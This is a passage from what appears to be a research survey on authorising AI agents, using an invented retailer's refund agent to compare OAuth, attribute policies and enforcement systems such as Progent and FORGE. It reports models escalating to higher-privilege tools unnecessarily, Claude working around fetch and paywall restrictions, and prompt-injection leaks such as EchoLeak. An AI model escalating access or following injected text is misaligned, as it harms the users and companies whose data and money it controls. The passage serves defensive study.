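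In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, by contrast, Tabata (2026) sees no need for a fundamentally new model. The July 2026 MCP specification, which Tabata reviews, tells applications to check which server issued a response and to keep credentials for one authorisation server away from others. It also explains how long-running agents can renew their tokens and request more access. Tabata's reason is that companies have handled these matters with OAuth for years. Kasselman and colleagues also prefer to combine existing standards, and warn that new ones often duplicate them.

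This is convincing for an agent that connects to many servers. Tabata says little about agents that delegate to other agents, where the critics see the problem.

The disagreement depends largely on whether contacting the authorisation server before each delegation would delay an agent too much. Prakash's own measurements suggest that the delay would often be acceptable. In a test with two agents, the language model took about 2.7 seconds, and AIP's checks took 2.4 milliseconds. If each request to an authorisation server took 50 milliseconds (an assumed figure), ten requests would add half a second. Contacting the server would also let the company apply its current policy at each step and keep a central record.

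For a single company with one authorisation server, OAuth therefore seems good enough for a few steps of delegation. Narrowing tokens are more attractive when the agents belong to different companies or can't rely on a connection. However, they don't fully address Ibrahim and Li's objection, because a macaroon's holder can add restrictions but can't authorise a useful action the issuer forgot.

The two approaches may also merge. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes an OAuth-based token that an agent can narrow offline, with limits on the tools and the values it may send to them. Asor is working on something similar. *Delegation Without Trust* describes each of the existing building blocks as mature, but considers it an open question whether they can control untrusted agents when combined.

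### Where the standards stand

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, wrote the original draft. The WIMSE group adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced it, according to the *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* status page. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal and may never become a standard.

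MCP lists EMA as a stable extension, but EMA depends on the ID-JAG specification, which was still an IETF draft in May 2026. Companies can use EMA now but may have to update their software later.

NIST has not yet decided what its own project will produce. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April. Galluzzo has since described a planned project to demonstrate the technology. But in November, the NIST centre responsible, NCCoE, was still asking on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether a demonstration or something else would be most useful. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously.

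Fisher and Galluzzo say in their NIST post that existing standards already allow narrow, short-lived tokens restricted to one service.

### How much access is open, and for how long

A rough calculation shows how much difference these tokens could make. Multiply the number of records a credential can open by the number of hours it works. Using the retailer's invented figures, a year-long key to all 2 million customer records gives:

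2,000,000 records × 8,760 hours = 17.52 billion record-hours

With 400 refund requests a day, the agent has 146,000 tasks a year. If it gets a ten-minute token to one record for each task, the total is:

146,000 tasks × 1 record × 1/6 hour ≈ 24,300 record-hours

On average, fewer than three of the ten-minute tokens would be valid at any moment, so a thief who stole all of them could open about three records. With the key, the thief could open 2 million records, about 720,000 times the average number exposed by the tokens.

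Record-hours don't measure risk, so this comparison doesn't show that the tokens are 720,000 times safer. If each ten-minute token opened all 2 million records, the total would be about 48.7 billion record-hours, nearly three times the figure for the key, because records are counted again for each overlapping token. Yet a thief who copied one token would have only ten minutes to use it, compared with up to a year for the key.

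Record-hours also give every hour of access equal weight, but a thief with the key might copy every record in the first afternoon and have no use for the rest of the year. The calculation leaves out refunds and the possibility that an intruder who took over the agent could keep requesting new tokens. To estimate the risk, the retailer would need to know how likely each kind of theft or misuse is, how much an attacker or a mistaken agent could do before someone stopped it, and how much harm that would cause.

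## What fixed roles, scopes and policies cannot decide

Suppose the retailer has replaced all its old keys. (The retailer, its staff and its figures are still invented.) The refund agent has its own identity, its tokens expire within minutes, nobody has stolen a credential, and every service checks each token properly. The agent's permissions still come from the support role, which an administrator defined before the first complaint arrived. In their NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that moving to modern authorisation protocols "doesn't automatically solve the problem" of broad access. An agent with a general instruction may try several ways to reach its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected it to need.

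### The permissions depend on the plan

An employee asks the agent to settle the complaint about the broken kettle. The agent could read order 58213, look at the customer's photo and refund $40. Or it could download the customer's full purchase history, send it to an outside fraud-scoring service, and refund $40 if the score is good. Both plans can produce the right refund, but the second gives another company years of the customer's purchase records.

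Zhou and Zhang express the condition that the agent's plan should meet as follows:

choose π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

- *g* is the goal, here to settle the kettle complaint.
- *q* is the lowest quality of result that the retailer will accept.
- Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality or better. The symbol ∈ means that the chosen plan, π, belongs to this set.
- A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires.
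- G is the set of permissions available under the current grant. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in A(π) is also in G.

If grant G covers only this order, its photo and a refund of up to $40, only the photo plan meets the condition, because the fraud-scoring plan also needs the purchase history and the outside service. If G is instead the whole support role, and support staff use the fraud-scoring service too, both plans meet the condition, and the agent can choose the more intrusive one without failing any check.

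Trimming permissions to fit the plan doesn't solve this. As Zhou and Zhang point out, even a program that works out exactly what a plan needs will grant too much access if the plan is unnecessarily intrusive. The fraud-scoring plan does need the purchase history. Least privilege therefore has to influence the choice of plan as well as the permissions.

An administrator who sets G in advance has to guess which plans will come up. If the order contains two broken kettles, a $40 grant is too small for a full refund, and the agent has to ask for more authority or offer the customer less. Granting $500 and access to every order avoids this, but also covers plans that nobody would have approved. The choice of *q* also affects access. If the retailer decides that every refund needs a fraud score, the photo plan drops out of Π_q(g), and this decision about quality widens the agent's access.

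It may also be unclear which plan uses less authority. One plan might open a sensitive record inside the company, while another sends less sensitive data outside it. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so the retailer has to decide which kind of exposure it considers worse.

### Which tools models choose

A company could leave the choice of tool to the model if models reliably chose the least powerful one that would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tests whether they do, using a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three standard and three with higher privileges. Any of the six can complete the task alone. For example, the agent could answer a question about someone's calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that opens the whole workspace, including email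 and files.

The agent has five turns. The standard tools return temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a failed connection. The agent can retry, switch to another standard tool, use a more powerful one or stop. The benchmark counts a scenario against the agent if it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones.

Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 used one in 53 of the 544, or just under 10%. In only 5 of those 53 scenarios did it go straight to the higher-privilege tool. In 13 it first tried one standard tool that failed, and in 35 it tried two that failed.

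Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce unnecessary escalation. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to the small model Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the scenarios contain no harmful requests.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October. It also measured how often agents try each standard tool once and then escalate. The original score doesn't count this as over-privileged, although a second call to any standard tool would have succeeded.

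| Model | Escalated early, Yang and colleagues | Escalated early, Parkinson and colleagues | Escalated at any point, rerun | Finished without escalating, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
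| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not tested | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful on the original measure, but it used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87% of scenarios. Llama's results differ greatly between the two studies. In the rerun, it often called tools that didn't exist after an error, so its low rate is partly due to unfinished tasks. Claude usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. That is safe in terms of privileges, but it would leave tasks such as a customer's refund unfinished.

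Parkinson and colleagues also labelled each tool with its privilege level. On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels halved early escalation, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but mostly by delaying it. The share of scenarios that the model finished without escalating rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool raised that share to 51.1%, but the model still escalated in 39.3% of scenarios. The researchers conclude that labels are a low-effort addition to enforcement but can't replace it.

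These rates don't show how often agents escalate in ordinary work, because the benchmark makes every standard tool fail at first. When nothing failed, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. Neither study included the strongest models available by October 2026, which may do better. But real services sometimes fail. Suppose the support role also includes a tool that credits customers' accounts directly, without checking for duplicate refunds. If the refund service times out, the agent could refund the kettle with that tool, and the policy would allow it.

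Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction, either to get past limits in its own fetch tool or to reach data that required a token or a fee.

### Text can steer an agent without holding any authority

The customer's message has to influence the agent because it identifies which order to look up, but the customer has no authority to decide what the retailer pays. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within the grant from a decision that expands the grant. In their example, an agent may send a report to a partner's designated contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which settles a choice the user has already allowed. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, following it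 would be a new disclosure, which the document can't authorise.

Suppose the kettle message reads, "Order 58213 arrived broken, and your supervisor agreed to $400 for the trouble." The message is good evidence of which order the customer means, but only a claim about what the supervisor agreed to, since the customer may have misunderstood a phone call. The support role allows refunds of up to $500, so the refund service would pay the $400 whether or not the supervisor had agreed to it.

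The retailer could record what each source may decide:

| Source | What it can settle | What it can't authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Which order she means, what went wrong | The amount of the refund |
| Order system | Price, date, buyer | An exception to the returns policy |
| Support supervisor | An exception within her own limit | A refund above that limit |

A role or scope cannot record who supplied the details of a request. The refund service checks whether the agent may pay $400, and the result is the same whether the figure came from a supervisor or a customer.

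Limiting the form of the text doesn't solve the problem either. The retailer might have a separate model read the correspondence and answer only yes or no to the question "Has a supervisor approved this refund?" A one-word answer can't contain hidden instructions, but if the model answers yes because the customer wrote that a supervisor had agreed, the retailer still pays the refund based on her claim. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the system has to check who has the authority to give the answer, however short it is.

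Summaries make the source harder to trace. The refund agent might note that the customer says a supervisor agreed to $400, and another agent might shorten this to "supervisor agreed to $400". The shorter version looks like an approval, although nobody with authority has given one.

### Permitted reads and sends can combine into a forbidden disclosure

The support role lets the refund agent read customer records and send emails to customers. The agent needs both permissions, but together they allow it to email one customer another customer's address.

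This could happen without an attacker. The customer asks whether other people have had trouble with the same kettle. The agent finds three similar complaints and describes them in its reply, naming the people who made them. The customer-record system has checked that the agent may read those complaints, and the mail service has checked that it may write to this customer, but neither has checked whether this customer may see those names.

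If a company has 2 million customers, an agent with separate permissions to read any customer's record and to email any customer can pair records with recipients in 4 trillion ways (2,000,000 × 2,000,000). Only 2 million of these pairs send a customer her own record. Narrow tokens greatly reduce this number, since an agent that can open only one record can't leak the others. But even the right record may contain things the customer shouldn't see, such as a note that staff suspect her of fraud.

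Zhou and Zhang state that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to transmit it. Using an outside service to process the document is also a disclosure. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. For example, an employee might be allowed to read a list of store closures and a staff directory, but not a list of who is about to lose their job.

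Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw that depended on such a combination. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, called it EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of software flaws, lists it as published on 11 June 2025 and rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

Copilot could read an organisation's internal content and send data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an outsider could therefore email an employee and get Copilot to retrieve confidential information from elsewhere and disclose it. The outsider needed no account at the company, and the employee didn't have to do anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. The paper reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

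It is unclear whether Copilot misclassified the outsider's text as a user's request, or classified it correctly and followed it anyway. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which uses EchoLeak as a case study, argues that investigators would need more of Microsoft's records to identify the cause. The cause matters less for authorisation, because in either case Copilot already had the access the leak required.

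ChatGPT's Deep Research tool had a similar flaw when connected to Gmail and the web. OpenAI fixed it in August 2025. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might not have noticed.

### An exact approval becomes a broad scope

Suppose an employee wants to tell the kettle's manufacturer about the fault. The refund agent writes a summary, and the employee approves one action, sending that summary to Alice, the manufacturer's contact. The retailer's system records the approval correctly, then issues the agent a token with the scope `mail.send`. The mail service receives a valid token for sending mail, but no information that the approval covered only that summary and Alice.

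Zhou and Zhang, whose example this adapts, give a condition that a system must meet to preserve the limits of an approval:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the approved policy, here "send this summary to Alice".
- M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that put the policy into practice, here the token and the mail service's rules.
- ℰ(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen, here any message to any address.
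- α translates these effects into the terms of the policy. For example, it matches an email address to the name Alice.
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, which here contains only one, the summary going to Alice.

The token also allows a message to Bob, which is outside ⟦P⟧, so the system fails the condition as soon as it issues the token, even if the agent never writes to Bob. A company that checks its logs only for actual violations could therefore miss the problem for months. A system that blocked all email would meet the condition but be useless, so the retailer also has to check that permitted work still gets done.

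The translation α can be wrong. If Alice's address is really a mailing list, a rule that permits mail to Alice permits it to everyone on the list. Tools can also change. If the mail tool starts storing copies with an outside company, the scope is still called `mail.send`, but sending a message now also discloses it to that company.

A program can check the condition automatically only if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a restricted formal language, the translation into that language accounts for every resource a call could reach, and nothing can bypass the controls. A scope like `mail.send` is only a label, with no formal description of effects.

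The scope `refunds.write` would likewise omit the kettle refund's limits, so the retailer's structured token specifies the order and the maximum amount.

### The case for existing policy models

A defender of existing access control could accept all these examples and blame the retailer's poor policy. Roles and scopes are crude, but ABAC has never been limited to job titles and departments. A company can also define attributes for the purpose of a task, the recipient of a message and the agent's earlier actions.

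NIST is considering the Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) standard, a form of ABAC that represents users, objects, attributes and policies in a single graph. Booth and colleagues write that NGAC supports delegation, least privilege and policy updates triggered by events, and consider it suitable for agents. For example, when the refund agent opens another customer's record, NGAC could remove the agent's permission to send external email for the rest of the task.

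Ibrahim and Li make a similar case for their relationship-based policies, which can represent roles as groups and include many attribute conditions. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend AuthZEN, a standard interface that lets the systems enforcing policies query a separate decision point. With it, the retailer wouldn't have to rewrite its rules for every service.

With these tools, the retailer could allow the refund agent to send an email only if:

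1. an employee has assigned the complaint to the agent;
2. the recipient is the customer who complained, or someone the employee has approved for that message;
3. every record the agent has opened during the task belongs to that customer.

This rule would block both the message to Bob and the reply that named other customers. A second rule could require a supervisor's approval in the ticket system for any refund above the item's price, which would stop the $400 payment. A third could allow direct account credits only for product recalls. Auditors can read such rules, and a policy engine returns the same decision whenever it receives the same attributes.

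Existing models can therefore express most of the necessary limits, as their defenders argue. But access decisions are only as good as the attributes they are based on, which someone has to supply.

### Who supplies the attributes

| Attribute | Possible source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order, price and buyer | Order system | Ordinary data errors |
| Recipient | Mail service | Mailing lists and forwarding |
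| A tool's level of privilege | Developer or security team | Judgement, and changes to the tool |
| Purpose | Ticket system or the agent | Too general, or open to manipulation |
| Earlier actions | Logs of each service | Missing records and unknown outcomes |
| Where the text of a reply came from | Usually nobody | The mail service receives only the finished text |

The order system and the mail service can supply their attributes without consulting the language model. A malicious message can't change the price of the kettle, and the mail service has the address it is about to deliver to. The retailer can use these attributes now to keep the limits on amounts and recipients that broad scopes lose.

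People can disagree even about simple attributes. Parkinson and colleagues had a language model label 3,264 tools as read, write or administer. An independent rater labelled 150 of the tools and agreed with the model on 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where the model had chosen "write". Errors did little harm when the labels served only as hints. The researchers kept most of the benefit even after replacing 30% of the accompanying cost ratings with random values. But if the labels were used to enforce access, one wrong label could give the agent an administrator's tool. The researchers add that labels must come from a source that the agent's input can't change.

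Purpose is harder to establish. The ticket system can confirm that an employee assigned the complaint to the agent, but "settle this complaint" fits both the photo plan and the fraud-scoring plan. The agent could give a more specific purpose for each action, but it has read the customer's message, and anyone who can manipulate its actions can probably manipulate its explanation too. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Some researchers instead derive permissions from the original task and check each action against them.

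An agent's history can be incomplete. Suppose the refund service times out after receiving the request for $40. If the log shows no refund, a rule allowing one refund per order will let the agent try again, and the customer may receive $80. Duplicate detection helps if the agent repeats the request with the same identifier. But as Zhou and Zhang note, an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the payment into two refunds of $20 or using a different tool. The policy engine should treat the first refund as possibly paid until the refund service confirms what happened.

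The origin of the text in a reply is the hardest information to supply, because the agent may paraphrase or combine what it has read. The retailer could avoid having to trace the text by using the rule that blocks email after the agent opens another customer's record. But if 60 of the 400 daily requests concern gifts, and the agent has to open both the buyer's and the recipient's records, the rule would block all 60 replies, or 15% of the total, including any that contained nothing private. To let the harmless replies through, the retailer would need information-flow control, which keeps restrictions attached to data as it passes from a record into an email.

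## Deriving permissions from the task and checking each action

A policy engine cannot enforce an instruction as vague as "Settle this complaint". But when the retailer's refund agent starts work on the broken kettle, the support ticket identifies the customer and the order, and the order system holds the price. (The retailer and its figures are still invented.) The retailer can turn these facts into permissions that last only for this task, then check each of the agent's tool calls against them.

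The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five ways a company can narrow what an agent is able to do. It can limit the tools the agent sees, check that the current step needs the chosen tool, restrict the arguments the agent sends to it, limit the amount of data that comes back, and limit the authority a sub-agent receives. For the refund agent, the arguments matter most because the same refund tool can pay any customer.

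### Turning a task into permissions

A developer can write the permissions by hand. *Task based authorization*, a guide to the open-source authorisation system OpenFGA, treats the task as a principal. In its example, a task can receive write access to a whole project or to a single ticket. The application then checks both the user's access and the task's. An employee at the retailer can read 2 million customer records, but a task linked to one record would let the agent read only that one.

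Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that examines the task, and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions. The retailer could use such a list to stop any task from having access to both other customers' records and outside email.

Handwritten permissions suit refunds, which follow a pattern. For less predictable work, software can compute the permissions from the agent's plan. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, have the agent submit the tool calls it intends to make. A solver then finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them:

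minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), such that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan

Here v is a scope, and x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The cost of a scope is the number of API methods, or individual operations, it permits.

Suppose the agent has to read order 58213 and the customer's photo. The scope `orders.read` permits four methods and `photos.read` permits four others, while `complaints.read` permits five, including the two the agent needs. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would permit eight methods in total, so MiniScope's solver chooses `complaints.read` instead. MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have.

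Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1–6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the least permissive set that would work 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. They also ran the solver on ready-made connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

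Counting a scope's methods is a crude way to weigh it, since one method for deleting records counts for less than five for reading them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that two sets of permissions can both be minimal with neither broader than the other, and that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solver's answer is unique. MiniScope also restricts access only at the level of the scope, so once the agent has `refunds.write`, MiniScope won't stop it from refunding the wrong order.

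A language model can write more specific permissions if it works only from trusted information. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which the model sees the user's request and details such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of any email. For each tool, the model states whether the agent may use it, sets a condition on the arguments, and gives a human-readable reason. Ordinary code then enforces the conditions.

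Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 file and email tasks on a Linux computer, and repeated the test five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 0 with a fixed policy that allowed no changes. They also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever urgent emails requested. The result is promising, but one planted email isn't enough to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

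The authorisation server can also decide an agent's permissions when the agent requests a token. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trusted proxy between the user and the agent that sends the user's original request to the authorisation server. There, a language model judges whether each tool the agent requests suits the task, and the server issues a token only for the tools the model approves.

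PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), derives the exact operation and its arguments from the user's request, so approval to send $40 to one person does not become general approval to send money. In its tests, PAuth admitted every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could produce a permission broader than the user intended.

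### Checking the calls

A language model may help to write the permissions, but ordinary code can enforce them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow a refund if the order is 58213 and the amount is at most $40. For each call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It collects the rules for the tool.
2. If a "forbid" rule matches the arguments, it blocks the call.
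3. Otherwise, if an "allow" rule matches, it lets the call through.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

By default, the agent then receives an explanation and can try something else.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the proposed policy would allow. If so, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. A malicious email might lead the model to propose broader access, but the change wouldn't take effect without approval.

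Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both benchmarks. In these tests, every policy expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

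Some models newer than GPT-4o resist hidden instructions better. Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 6.8% of attacks without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Progent checks a call's arguments as written, but they may not show which data the call will reach. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) has each application supply a function that translates a call into the resources it needs. The resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year, for example, covers its months and days. AC4A starts with everything the call needs, subtracts what each existing permission covers, and allows the call only if nothing is left.

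For example, the refund agent might request a customer's orders from January to March when it has permission only for January and February. AC4A blocks the call because no permission covers March, and it can show the user what is missing. It can also hide parts of a web page from an agent that works through a browser. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These examples show how it works but don't measure how often it stops an attack.

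Other rules depend on what happened earlier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with arrows from each event to later ones it may have influenced. Before the agent acts, FORGE follows the arrows back from the proposed action and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying data. The retailer could use it to block a refund above the item's price unless a supervisor's approval was among the events that led to the refund.

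FORGE's tests include simulated customer service, which is close to the refund agent's work. The agents had the business rules in their instructions throughout, and FORGE enforced the same rules from outside. Across three models, completion rose from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail and from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline. In the retail cases where FORGE blocked at least one action, the gain was 8.3 percentage points. FORGE explains each block, which probably helped the agents correct themselves.

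| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Ten applications | — | — | 1–6% more time; users confirm 18–60% of simulated requests |
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks | — | 14.0 → 12.0 | — |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | 6% of policy updates need approval |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same | — |
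| FORGE | AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 → 7.7 seconds per run |
| FORGE | Retail service | — | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 → 63.6 seconds |
| FORGE | Airline service | — | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 → 70.7 seconds |

Each arrow points from the result without the system to the result with it, and a dash means the test produced no comparable figure. The AgentDojo results for Progent and FORGE don't show which is better, because FORGE's baseline already included a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result, and Shi and colleagues left out two attacks they considered unrealistic.

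FORGE's check typically takes less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from the extra model calls after FORGE blocks an action. In a small test with classified files, these calls helped increase running time by 35% to 104%, depending on the policy.

### Resources the agent acquires during the task

A policy can't identify a specific item that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the refund agent creates return label R-3051 for the kettle, then needs to cancel it because the address is wrong. Permission to cancel any label would let the agent cancel other customers' labels too, but without permission to cancel labels, it can't correct its own mistake.

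Progent could add permission to cancel R-3051 after the agent creates it, but someone would have to approve the change because it expands the policy. Updates based on information the agent discovers often need no approval because they only narrow the policy. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the policy first lets the agent send a Slack message to anyone, then only to "alice" once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates expanded the policy.

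AC4A can let an agent create resources without letting it change existing ones. A permission on a resource also covers anything later added beneath it. If the retailer stores return labels under their orders, permission to change order 58213 would also cover R-3051. But if staff later start storing fraud notes under the order, an agent with permission to read the order could read those too.

The relationships that Ibrahim and Li use for permissions can change while the agent works. For example, the retailer's label service could record that this task created R-3051, and a general rule could let each task cancel the labels it created. The label service should make this record, not the agent. Otherwise the agent could claim to have created any label, or treat a key it found in a file as part of its task, as the PocketOS agent did.

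An agent may also create sub-agents. CapScope, a system for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the code repository. The agent can then propose permissions for each sub-agent within that ceiling. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to propose narrower permissions. In its case study, a main agent assigns satellite images, survey measurements and a legal boundary definition to three sub-agents. The trained model gave each sub-agent fewer tools and files than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. Training makes good proposals more likely, but the ceiling is still needed to limit bad ones.

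### Where to put the check

The retailer can check calls inside the agent's framework, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or at the service that carries out the action.

| Place | What it can see | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, proposed calls, earlier events and sub-agents | Code that reaches a service without going through the framework |
| Gateway | Calls and arguments from every agent that uses it | Built-in tools and direct connections |
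| Target service | Every request it receives, and its own current records | Another route to the same data, such as a direct database login |

A check inside the framework has the most information about the task, but frameworks may not include one by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but don't authorise each call. Developers also have to make sure the check covers every route out of the agent. For instance, FORGE doesn't detect data that the agent's code sends through a raw network connection.

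A gateway can protect an agent without changes to the agent's code. Progent can run as a gateway, but then it cannot check tools built into the agent. It can check those too when it runs as a library inside the agent's framework. MiniScope's gateway also holds the user's credentials, so an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credentials for the service unless it finds them elsewhere.

The refund service has the price of the kettle and a record of any refund already paid, and it receives the request whichever agent or gateway sends it. But it has no record of what the agent read beforehand, or of which complaint the agent is working on unless the token identifies the complaint. The retailer should therefore enforce limits on the amount and number of refunds at the refund service, and use the framework or gateway for rules about the task and its history.

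### The refund agent's policy

For the kettle complaint, the complete policy is short:

```
customer = 7731      # from the support ticket
order    = 58213     # from the support ticket
limit    = $40       # order value, from the order system

read_customer(id):
    allow if id = customer

read_order(id):
    allow if id = order

pay_refund(id, amount):
    allow if id = order
         and amount > 0
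         and amount <= limit
         and number of refunds already paid on order = 0

any other call:
    block
```

The language model supplies none of the values at the top, so the customer's message can't change them. The refund service sends the money to the card used to pay for the order, and the agent can't choose a different destination.

This policy prevents several of the earlier problems. The agent can't refund the customer's last five orders, because the order numbers don't match. It can't pay the $400 that the supervisor supposedly promised, open the records of other customers who complained about the kettle, or credit the customer's account directly. But the agent could still refund $40 to someone whose kettle isn't broken.

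To send a reply or create a return label, the agent would need further rules, and replies would also need information-flow control.

### How one refund can become two

The last condition on `pay_refund` doesn't guarantee a single refund. Suppose the main agent assigns the complaint to two sub-agents by mistake:

| Time | Event | Refunds recorded as paid |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Sub-agent A's request passes the check | 0 |
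| 10:00:00.1 | Sub-agent B's request passes the check | 0 |
| 10:00:00.3 | The service pays A's request | 1 |
| 10:00:00.4 | The service pays B's request | 2 |

Although each sub-agent obeyed the policy, the retailer paid $80 instead of $40. If the bank's reply is lost, a retry can also cause a double payment, because the service has no record of the first one.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports that a legitimate payment was duplicated in a pilot experiment with fixed permissions. The permissions specified the action and the resource, but did not limit how many times the agent could act or take into account what it had done before. Progent's rules have the same limitation because they apply to one call at a time. FORGE considers earlier events, but a rule that checks only the events leading to each payment could miss a duplicate made at the same time, because neither payment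 led to the other.

The refund service can prevent this by reserving the refund before it pays. It checks for an earlier refund and records the new one in a single atomic step, which means that no other request can come between the check and the record. The request also needs a stable identifier that stays the same on every retry:

```
pay_refund(order, amount, request_id):
    in one atomic step:
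        if request_id is already recorded:
            refuse if the order or amount differs
            otherwise use the existing record
        else if order has a pending or paid refund:
            refuse
        else:
            record request_id, order and amount as pending

    if the record is marked paid or rejected:
        return that result

    send the payment to the bank with request_id
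    if the bank confirms, mark the record paid
    if the bank rejects it, mark the record rejected
    if no reply arrives, leave the record pending
```

If the two sub-agents use different identifiers, the service refuses whichever request arrives second, because the order already has a pending refund. If they use the same identifier, both requests may reach the bank, but the bank recognises the repeat and pays once. It does the same when an agent retries after a lost reply. The bank must keep identifiers for at least as long as the agent might retry. Otherwise, the retailer would have to ask the bank whether it had already paid before sending the payment again.

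The retailer should create the identifier when it assigns the complaint, because an agent that generates a new one after a timeout has in effect made a new request. The service would still refuse a second refund on the same order, even if each refund is only $20. But every tool that can return money has to use the same record of reservations. If direct account credits have their own record, the customer could receive both a refund and a credit.

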